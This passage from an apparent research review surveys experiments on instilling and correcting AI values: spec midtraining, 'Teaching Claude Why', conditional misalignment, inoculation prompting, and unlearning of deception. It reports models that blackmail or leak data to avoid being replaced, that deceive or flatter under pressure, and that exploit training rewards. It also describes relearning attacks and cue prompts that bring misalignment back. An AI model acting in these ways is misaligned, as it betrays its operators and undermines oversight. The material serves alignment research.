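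They also used a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for signs of disbelief inside the model. It translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely later. When the original model read a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the newly trained model, these words came up no more often for a false fact in the tags than for a true one. The model could therefore lack this sign of disbelief and still give up the fact under mild pressure.

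One advantage of training on many facts instead of one was that the model kept most of its ability to distinguish real people and places from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. Ordinary SDF damaged that ability. Strengthening one false belief can apparently weaken a model's general ability to tell what is real.

### Which measure comes closest to entrenchment

Of the three measures, resistance to challenge comes closest to entrenchment in AGM theory, which is how reluctantly an agent gives up a belief. Generality tests whether a model believes what follows from its other beliefs, which is an assumption of AGM theory. Probes and the Jacobian lens test whether a model represents a statement as true, which is closer to testing whether the belief is in the belief set than how firmly the agent holds it. This would explain how Sutradhar and Roger's model could pass the internal test and do worse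 under pushback.

Even resistance to challenge is an imperfect measure, because it also depends on how readily the model defers to anyone who disagrees. A model might abandon a true belief just as quickly, so researchers need to challenge true facts in the same way and compare the results. The model in the gravity example also kept the false law in one kind of task and rejected it in another, so no single ordering of its beliefs describes its behavior in both.

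The number of documents needed to implant a false fact is closer to the numerical firmness of a ranking function, but it measures how firmly the model held the old belief. To measure how firmly it holds the new one, researchers would have to train the model on the true fact again and count the documents needed to restore the old belief. That count might not match the number of objections needed in conversation.

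### How learned principles change later fine-tuning

Documents can state values as well as facts, but a model that knows which values its developer wants may not act on them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models on both documents and examples of behaviour. After pretraining, they trained the models on generated texts discussing a model spec, a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that followed the spec.

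Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. They wrote two specs with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but different reasons for them. One spec based the preferences on affordability, and the other on a liking for things associated with American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

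The two models generalised differently. The first preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, which the cheese conversations never mentioned. The second expressed more pro-American opinions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese preferences showed these wider values less strongly. The documents apparently determined how the models interpreted the cheese examples, and training on the examples led the models to act on that interpretation.

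Li and colleagues then tried to correct a more serious disposition. In a set of tests called agentic misalignment, a model manages a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this through harmful acts, such as leaking confidential data. The researchers wrote a spec that drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explained why fear of replacement distorts judgement and why a model should be wary of deciding that its ends justify harm. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary conversations with one question and one answer, very unlike the tests.

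| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced how much fine-tuning the models needed. With them, Qwen2.5-32B reached a similar result using about one-fortieth as many examples. Qwen3-32B, however, did as well without the documents when fine-tuned on enough answers with written reasoning. Both approaches brought the rate near zero, so the test could no longer show a difference.

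These tests come closer to measuring firmness than the cheese experiment does. The cheese experiment shows how far a preference spreads when nothing opposes it. In the email scenario, the model can protect its position or its assigned goal only by violating a norm, so its choice shows whether it puts the norm first.

### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic used similar methods on its own models. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame the models' safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat and included almost no situations where the model could use software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the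 AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios built like the tests, in which the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Every example showed the model declining the unethical option. In one version, the answers often ignored that option. In another, the researchers added instructions that led the model to discuss its values while writing the answers, then removed those instructions before training. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

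| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, right action only | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, right action with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row covers "difficult advice" data, in which a user rather than the model faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect at a power company asks whether automated defences should have more freedom to act without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs and leaves the decision to the people responsible. These conversations involved no tools and no threat to the model, yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that resembled the tests. The post's summary gives the final rate as zero,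 but its detailed comparisons imply about 1%.

The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers, each of which Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, the same kind of training left the rate at 19%. Not revising the users' questions raised it only to 2%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that follow it. Many stories described the AI character's thoughts and showed it setting boundaries or staying calm in a hard conversation. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large collection of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other misaligned actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

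The models that remembered the constitution best also tended to do better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test, so they had learned more than how to recite it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model, did this. The models had apparently learned some of what the documents taught as facts about a character rather than as their own views.

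Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model's own responses. They rewarded four versions of a smaller Claude model for harmless behaviour, and the three that had trained on the constitutional documents kept their advantage. The researchers report that the two kinds of training reinforced each other. This is encouraging for developers who need a correction to survive the rest of training, but it is a mild test of firmness because both kinds of training promoted the same conduct. The researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

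### Where the training generalises poorly

Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can improve its score without correcting its wider disposition. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on such scenarios and found no improvement on separate automated audits for many kinds of misconduct. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score on those audits. Among production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never committed blackmail in them, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. After such training, a model's score on the original test no longer indicates much about its behaviour elsewhere.

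Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports mixed success with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained the model on documents describing Gemini as having certain good traits, on chats in which it displayed them, or on both. Training on the chats improved its behaviour on all four tests, including one in which a simulated patient tries to get a therapist to endorse delusions, and training on the documents helped on most of them. The team spent many weeks getting the documents to work at all, and early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. The first models trained on documents could state the desired traits but did not reliably act on them in conversation.

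A trait can also spread too far. The Google DeepMind team tried to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but almost all of them showed situations that called for clarification, so the model learned to ask for it everywhere, even in response to "What is 1+1?". Mixing in ordinary chat helped prevent such effects.

Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update dates from December 2026, seven months after the results on difficult advice. It does not contradict the earlier experiments, which found large differences between kinds of training, but it is a reason not to assume that success on a few fictional dilemmas and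 one set of audits will carry over to everything a model does.

### Whether reasons support a value or widen the training data

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn why an action is right as well as which action is right. A simpler possibility, for some of their results, is that explanations help merely because they make the training text more varied. *Broadening the training set for alignment* calls wider training data a classic way to improve generalisation in neural networks, and recommends covering more types of decision and more contexts.

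Variety in the training data helps. Slocum and colleagues found that diverse documents made models apply a fact more widely. Kutasov and colleagues found that behaviour on the blackmail-type tests improved somewhat faster when they added descriptions of tools to their reinforcement learning tasks, even though the tools were useless for the tasks and the descriptions contained no ethical reasons.

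The content of the answers must matter as well as the variety of situations. When the scenarios resembled the tests, answers with and without ethical reasoning came from the same set of situations and ended in the same choice, but the misalignment rate was about 3% after training on answers with the reasoning and 15% after training on answers without it. Some of these comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had exactly 8,000 conversations. It is less clear which part of the content matters. The temporary instructions asked for things like honesty, openness and deference to human decisions, so the answers may have taught the model additional principles as well as reasons for its choice.

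Li and colleagues made the closest comparison between reasons and breadth. They expanded a spec of five rules in two ways, to about the same length. One version explained the values behind each rule, and the other split the rules into many narrower ones. The models trained on the same number of tokens. Both expansions reduced harmful actions, but explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with extra rules.

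That result suggests that reasons can make a rule harder to argue away. They might support the rule, or they might clarify what it covers, as the two accounts of the cheese preferences did. To separate these effects, researchers could teach a model a value along with a reason and then convince it that the reason is false. The value should weaken if the reason was supporting it, but might survive if the reason only helped the model learn how widely to apply it. In an online forum comment, Birardi proposes another control, a "neutral constitution" with traits such as answering questions when asked. If training on it improved behaviour as much as training on ethical principles, the improvement would probably come from practice across many situations.

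Giving a model reasons for a value can also make the value more vulnerable. In a belief base, a value that rests on a single reason is lost when that reason is removed. Language models may give up a conclusion even when other reasons still support it. When Park and colleagues withdrew one of two reasons that were each sufficient for a choice, their models often abandoned the choice. Refuting one of a model's reasons for honesty might therefore weaken its honesty even if other good reasons remain.

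## How long corrections of misaligned behaviour last

Developers often discover a bad disposition only after training, and then have to correct the finished model. Fine-tuning can do this quickly, at least in models that researchers have misaligned on purpose, but the behaviour may return when a prompt resembles the original bad examples or when the model is trained further.

### Realignment within 35 steps

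Wang and colleagues, the OpenAI team that linked emergent misalignment to persona features, also tried to reverse it. They fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

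After 180 steps, the rates of all the bad behaviours in a wider set had fallen, but some were still above their original level. The model repaired with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the original domain undo more of the bad training, while examples from another domain mainly stop its effects from spreading.

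Such models can often be repaired quickly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) misaligned three open models with 12 kinds of bad data, then retrained each version on 12 kinds of good data. Misalignment was low after most combinations, whether or not the good data resembled the bad. Epifano repaired a model by training it on correct medical answers, but its own medical answers still scored 10 to 13 points out of 100 below the original model's. He leaves open whether the training removed the bad tendency or only suppressed it.

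### Answer length and repeated training

Researchers can test whether a correction lasts by repeating the training that caused the misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. In other runs they began and ended with the safe answers. Throughout training, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight general questions and had another model judge them.

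The safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were at first much longer than the risky ones. With these, about 40 examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again. They report similar trends with bad medical advice.

The paper's abstract also says that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, although the caption to the relevant plot describes realignment soon after the lengths were matched. The loss of lasting protection is the clearer result, but it comes from one model, and the paper does not explain why longer answers would protect it.

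In Epifano's experiment, correct medical answers repaired the model far better than ordinary chat of similar length did. The content of the examples therefore mattered, and length cannot explain every successful repair. This comparison doesn't show how long the repair would last.

Repeated correction may also become less effective. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put a Llama 3.1 model through five rounds of harmful and safe training. With one public dataset of human preferences, the first safe round lowered an unsafety score from 0.74 to 0.63, but in later rounds the score stayed close to 0.77. Even when both kinds of training used the same dataset, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, the safe rounds did not exactly undo the harmful ones. The model's general usefulness declined modestly over the five rounds.

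### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

A misaligned model can pass the usual tests because their questions do not resemble its bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models on general questions with and without cues resembling that data. They use the term "conditional misalignment" for misalignment that appears only when such a cue is present.

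In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. For a question about making quick money, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 4.3% when the question mentioned the maritime industry. The bad behaviour had spread beyond recipes, but only in contexts related to fish or the sea.

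They then combined insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, either mixed or one after the other. The cue was a system prompt that asked the model to write its answer inside a Python template. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for GPT-4o.

| Training data | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat, mixed | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat, mixed | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
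| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | About 0.1 or less | 0.41 |

Dubiński and colleagues count both approaches as leaving conditional misalignment, but the amounts differ greatly. Training on chat afterwards left about a fiftieth as much misalignment as mixing in 80% chat, even though insecure code made up more than a third of all the examples when the chat came afterwards. The remaining 0.41% came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o scored 0%, so this remainder is still an effect of the bad training.

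Fine-tuning on bad examples may change the model's behaviour everywhere, or it may link the behaviour to features of the prompt, such as a code template. Training on ordinary chat counteracts the general change but does little to break the link, because the chat contains no code templates. A developer who doesn't know what was in the bad data may never think to test the right cue.

The type of task can also act as a cue. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models became misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in their training tasks. Safety training on chat removed the misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents.

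### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent a bad disposition from spreading. The developer leaves the bad examples in the training data but adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then removes the instruction when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learns both habits. If every training example begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English but still often uses capitals.

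Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. This could work because the push on the correct next token's score during training is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction does not make capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn those.

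For emergent misalignment, the researchers trained models with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code and two other datasets, while the models still learned the narrow habit in the training data. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors had no such effect. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it tends to prevent it afterwards. Developers can therefore compare instructions without training a model on each one.

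The instruction can itself become a cue for misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the same "malicious, evil" instruction. The model then gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not.

In another experiment, the training data mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Inoculating it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs, but restoring the instruction brought the rate close to 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back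 in some of the models. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts brought it back, so the risk depends heavily on the wording.

Two later papers also find that loosely related prompts can act as cues. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token in the instruction and found that prompts containing the token raised misalignment, often even when they negated the instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that restore more of the bad behaviour produce activations closer to those from the inoculation prompt. Developers might use this similarity to look for dangerous prompts without guessing them.

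Inoculation works better when the training data are closer to what the model would have written under the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, then tested it on general questions with the inoculation prompt restored. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the trivia answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written them, harmless and opposite versions of the prompt no longer triggered misaligned answers. Qwen3-32B did not show the same benefit.

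Written reasoning in the training data also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it was associated with a fall from 18.4% to 3.1%, but a version that kept only the empty reasoning markers already scored 6.3%.

These differences may help explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success. They reported that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers and reasoning. But they tested without the inoculation prompt, so those percentages do not measure misalignment when the prompt is present again.

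### Unlearning when a model deceives

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) applies unlearning to a behaviour instead of a fact. In the paper's example, a model has learned that Concorde was assembled in Filton, but agrees with a user's wrong guess when the system prompt includes an instruction to please the user. Tang and Khanna want to remove the link between the pressure and the false answer without removing the knowledge.

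Their forget set comes from the model's own answers. They ask each question twice, once under pressure and once neutrally, and keep the pair only if the model answers truthfully in the neutral case and contradicts that answer under pressure. Most pairs involve agreeing with a user, and the rest involve system prompts that give the model a reason to lie about a fact. They then compare several ways of training on these pairs.

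Negative preference optimisation (NPO), described earlier for facts, makes the deceptive answer less likely but does not specify what should replace it. Counterfactual distillation trains the model to give the same answer and reasoning under pressure as it gives in the neutral case. The paper's own method, PACT, uses the same honest answer but adds a short passage to the reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to follow it. PACT also has a retain set of harmless uses of system prompts, such as formatting rules, characters to play and secrets to keep.

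The table gives results for two reasoning models with 32 billion weights, a DeepSeek-R1 model and QwQ, in that order.

| Training | Deceptive answers (%) | Secrets kept, out of 30 | System instructions followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 / 66.6 | 28 / 27 | 82.4 / 94.2 |
| NPO | 25.0 / 2.5 | 25 / 18 | 82.6 / 96.6 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 2.5 / 0.7 | 2 / 2 | 54.8 / 74.8 |
| PACT | 2.5 / 1.0 | 25 / 28 | 81.4 / 93.6 |

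On QwQ, NPO often removed the false statement but kept the flattering tone, so the model still told users how close they were to the truth. Counterfactual distillation removed nearly all the deception but taught the models to ignore the system prompt. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge changed little, so those tests would not have revealed the damage. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a similar method against inoculation cues, training the model to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt as it gives without it. Anyone using that method would need to check that the model still follows harmless instructions.

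Models trained with PACT kept the relevant knowledge. Under pressure, the models answered 49.2% and 73.1% of the questions correctly, up from 6.7% and 4.9% before training and almost exactly as many as in the neutral case. But on questions they could not answer alone, they accepted only 25% to 30% of correct suggestions, down from about 80%. They also accepted far fewer false suggestions, and a model cannot tell correct suggestions from false ones on such questions.

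Counterfactual distillation also reduced flattery that nobody had asked for. When Tang and Khanna removed the system prompt and left only the user's wrong claim, it lowered the rate of giving in from 16.9% to 3.9% on the DeepSeek model and from 8.8% to 0% on QwQ. They did not run this test on PACT, which trains towards the same answers.

PACT's effects did not last under a relearning attack. After ten training steps on deceptive answers from the forget set, an automatic check flagged deception in 59.3% of QwQ's answers, up from 2.9% after PACT. The DeepSeek model rose from 6.8% to 78.6%, above its original rate of 63.1%. Ten examples from questions outside the forget set worked about as well.

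The attack probably restored an existing habit more than it taught a new one. When Tang and Khanna gave the original models the same ten examples, the models began to give in on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had told the truth. However, the models had resisted pressure on those questions, so their answers may have been harder to corrupt. Separate evidence comes from tests of the activations, which showed that the trained models still detected the pressure and that training had added an opposing shift in the later layers, which a few steps could cancel. The training therefore suppressed the habit, even though its objective came from unlearning.

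Ordinary further training was much less harmful. After 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions, the models corrected with counterfactual distillation had deception rates of 2.2% (QwQ) and 5.8% (the DeepSeek model), close to their rates before those steps.

Tang and Khanna also tried to harden counterfactual distillation by simulating the attack during training. After this hardening, ten deceptive examples raised QwQ's rate to only 4.0%, but the protection failed at 25 examples. An attack with three times the simulated learning rate raised QwQ's rate to 72.9%. The hardening also took ten times as much computing power per step, and the models' reasoning almost stopped mentioning the user. Tang and Khanna have not yet combined the hardening with PACT.

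### Practising recovery from a bad answer

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for a correction that would last even if the model was trained again on the original bad data. One of their test models, based on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, followed planted hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. Another had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code.

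A common form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, has the model write several answers to a prompt and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Once the model mostly behaves well, it rarely starts a bad answer and so gets little practice at abandoning one. The researchers' method, PEARL, supplies that practice:

1. It collects bad answers from the misaligned model.
2. It cuts each one off at a random point and has the model continue from there. The model also answers the same prompt from the beginning.
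3. It scores only the words the model has just written, giving higher scores to continuations that turn away from the bad behaviour.
4. It strengthens the best continuations from each starting point.

The researchers then trained the corrected models on insecure code again. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to eight general questions. GRPO and PEARL both began with a short round of fine-tuning on safe answers.

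| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 insecure examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| Corrected with secure code | 4.6 | 11.3 | 16.8 |
| Corrected with safe answers | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.4 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

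Training on secure code, which corrected the model quickly in Wang and colleagues' work, gave little protection against misalignment returning. But the corrected model did not become misaligned faster than the original model, which had never been trained on insecure code, so the return of misalignment is not evidence that a hidden copy of the earlier disposition survived the correction.

The first row also makes it hard to describe PEARL as erasure. If PEARL had only erased the effects of the insecure code, the model should have been about as easy to misalign as the original. It was far harder to misalign, so the training must have added some resistance. Some of that resistance may come from the earlier training on insecure code, since a model that still predicts such code well has little left to learn from it. That would apply to the other corrected models too, so it does not explain PEARL's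 lead over them. He and colleagues describe their goal as suppression.

PEARL also learned from up to three times as many answers as GRPO. When the researchers gave both methods the same number of answers and left out the initial fine-tuning, GRPO reached only 1.5% after 18,000 examples, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. Most of GRPO's weakness in the main table was therefore due to something other than its lack of recovery practice. GPT-4o-mini had both supplied the rewards and judged the results, but three other judge models also scored PEARL at 0.5% or less.

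The model that followed hints was harder to correct permanently. The researchers measured how often a planted hint changed a correct answer to the wrong one it suggested. PEARL lowered this rate from 70.3% to 2.0%, well below the original model's 26.1%, and the corrected model answered questions without hints slightly better than the original did. Retraining on 2,000 bad examples raised the rate to 21.8%, compared with 35.5% for a model corrected by fine-tuning on right answers. After training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rates were 4.1% for PEARL and 11.1% for fine-tuning. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning on right answers lasted better than PEARL through retraining on 2,000 bad examples. He and colleagues think this is because developers can target a narrow habit directly with suitable examples.

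Unrelated reasoning examples did not bring back the broad misalignment from insecure code under any of the methods tested. But the eight questions contain no coding cue, so these results don't rule out the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

### When unlearning one refusal weakens others

Unlearning a behaviour can also create new problems. A developer might want a model to stop refusing questions about computer security so that security professionals can use it. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) collected two models' refusals on one subject, used NPO to make those refusals less likely, and then measured refusals on six other subjects.

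The effect spread most when they unlearned refusals about safety, a broad category drawn from tests of harmful requests. These are the percentages of prompts that Mistral-7B refused:

| Subject | Original | After unlearning safety refusals | With retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |

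Unlearning refusals about cybersecurity did less damage. It lowered refusals on that subject from 67% to 6% and on safety from 94% to 64%, but most other rates changed little. In Qwen-7B, safety refusals fell only from 98% to 91%.

The retain data consisted of refusals from the other subjects and some harmless examples. It fully restored refusals on cybersecurity but only partly restored those on bias and privacy. In Qwen-7B, however, refusals on cybersecurity recovered only from 13% to 55%, well below the original 93%. A developer also has to know which subjects to include. The activations may help, because subjects whose representations overlapped more with the target in an early layer tended to lose more refusals. This is only a correlation, and the researchers looked for it in few cases.

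Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals. A model may answer more harmful questions without volunteering malicious advice the way models trained on insecure code do. The experiment does show that removing one behaviour can change others that share its representations, even when the forget set covers only one subject.

### Corrections and tests of how long they last

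The percentages below come from different models and measures of bad behaviour, so they are comparable only within a study.

| Correction | Test | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Safe financial advice, answer lengths matched (Rao and colleagues) | Risky advice again | Returned |
| Insecure code mixed with 80% chat (Dubiński and colleagues) | Coding cue | Below 0.4% without the cue, 22.3% with it |
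| 10,000 chat examples after insecure code (Dubiński and colleagues) | Coding cue | About 0.1% or less without the cue, 0.41% with it |
| Inoculation, GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers (Dubiński and colleagues) | Inoculation prompt restored | 11.6% with the prompt |
| Counterfactual distillation, QwQ (Tang and Khanna) | 100 steps on honest answers | 1.1% before, 2.2% after |
| PACT, QwQ (Tang and Khanna) | Ten steps on deceptive answers | 2.9% before, 59.3% after |
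| Secure code after insecure code (He and colleagues) | 18,000 insecure examples | 4.6% before, 16.8% after |
| PEARL, broad misalignment (He and colleagues) | 18,000 insecure examples | 1.0% before, 1.7% after |
| PEARL, following hints (He and colleagues) | 2,000 examples of following hints | 2.0% before, 21.8% after |
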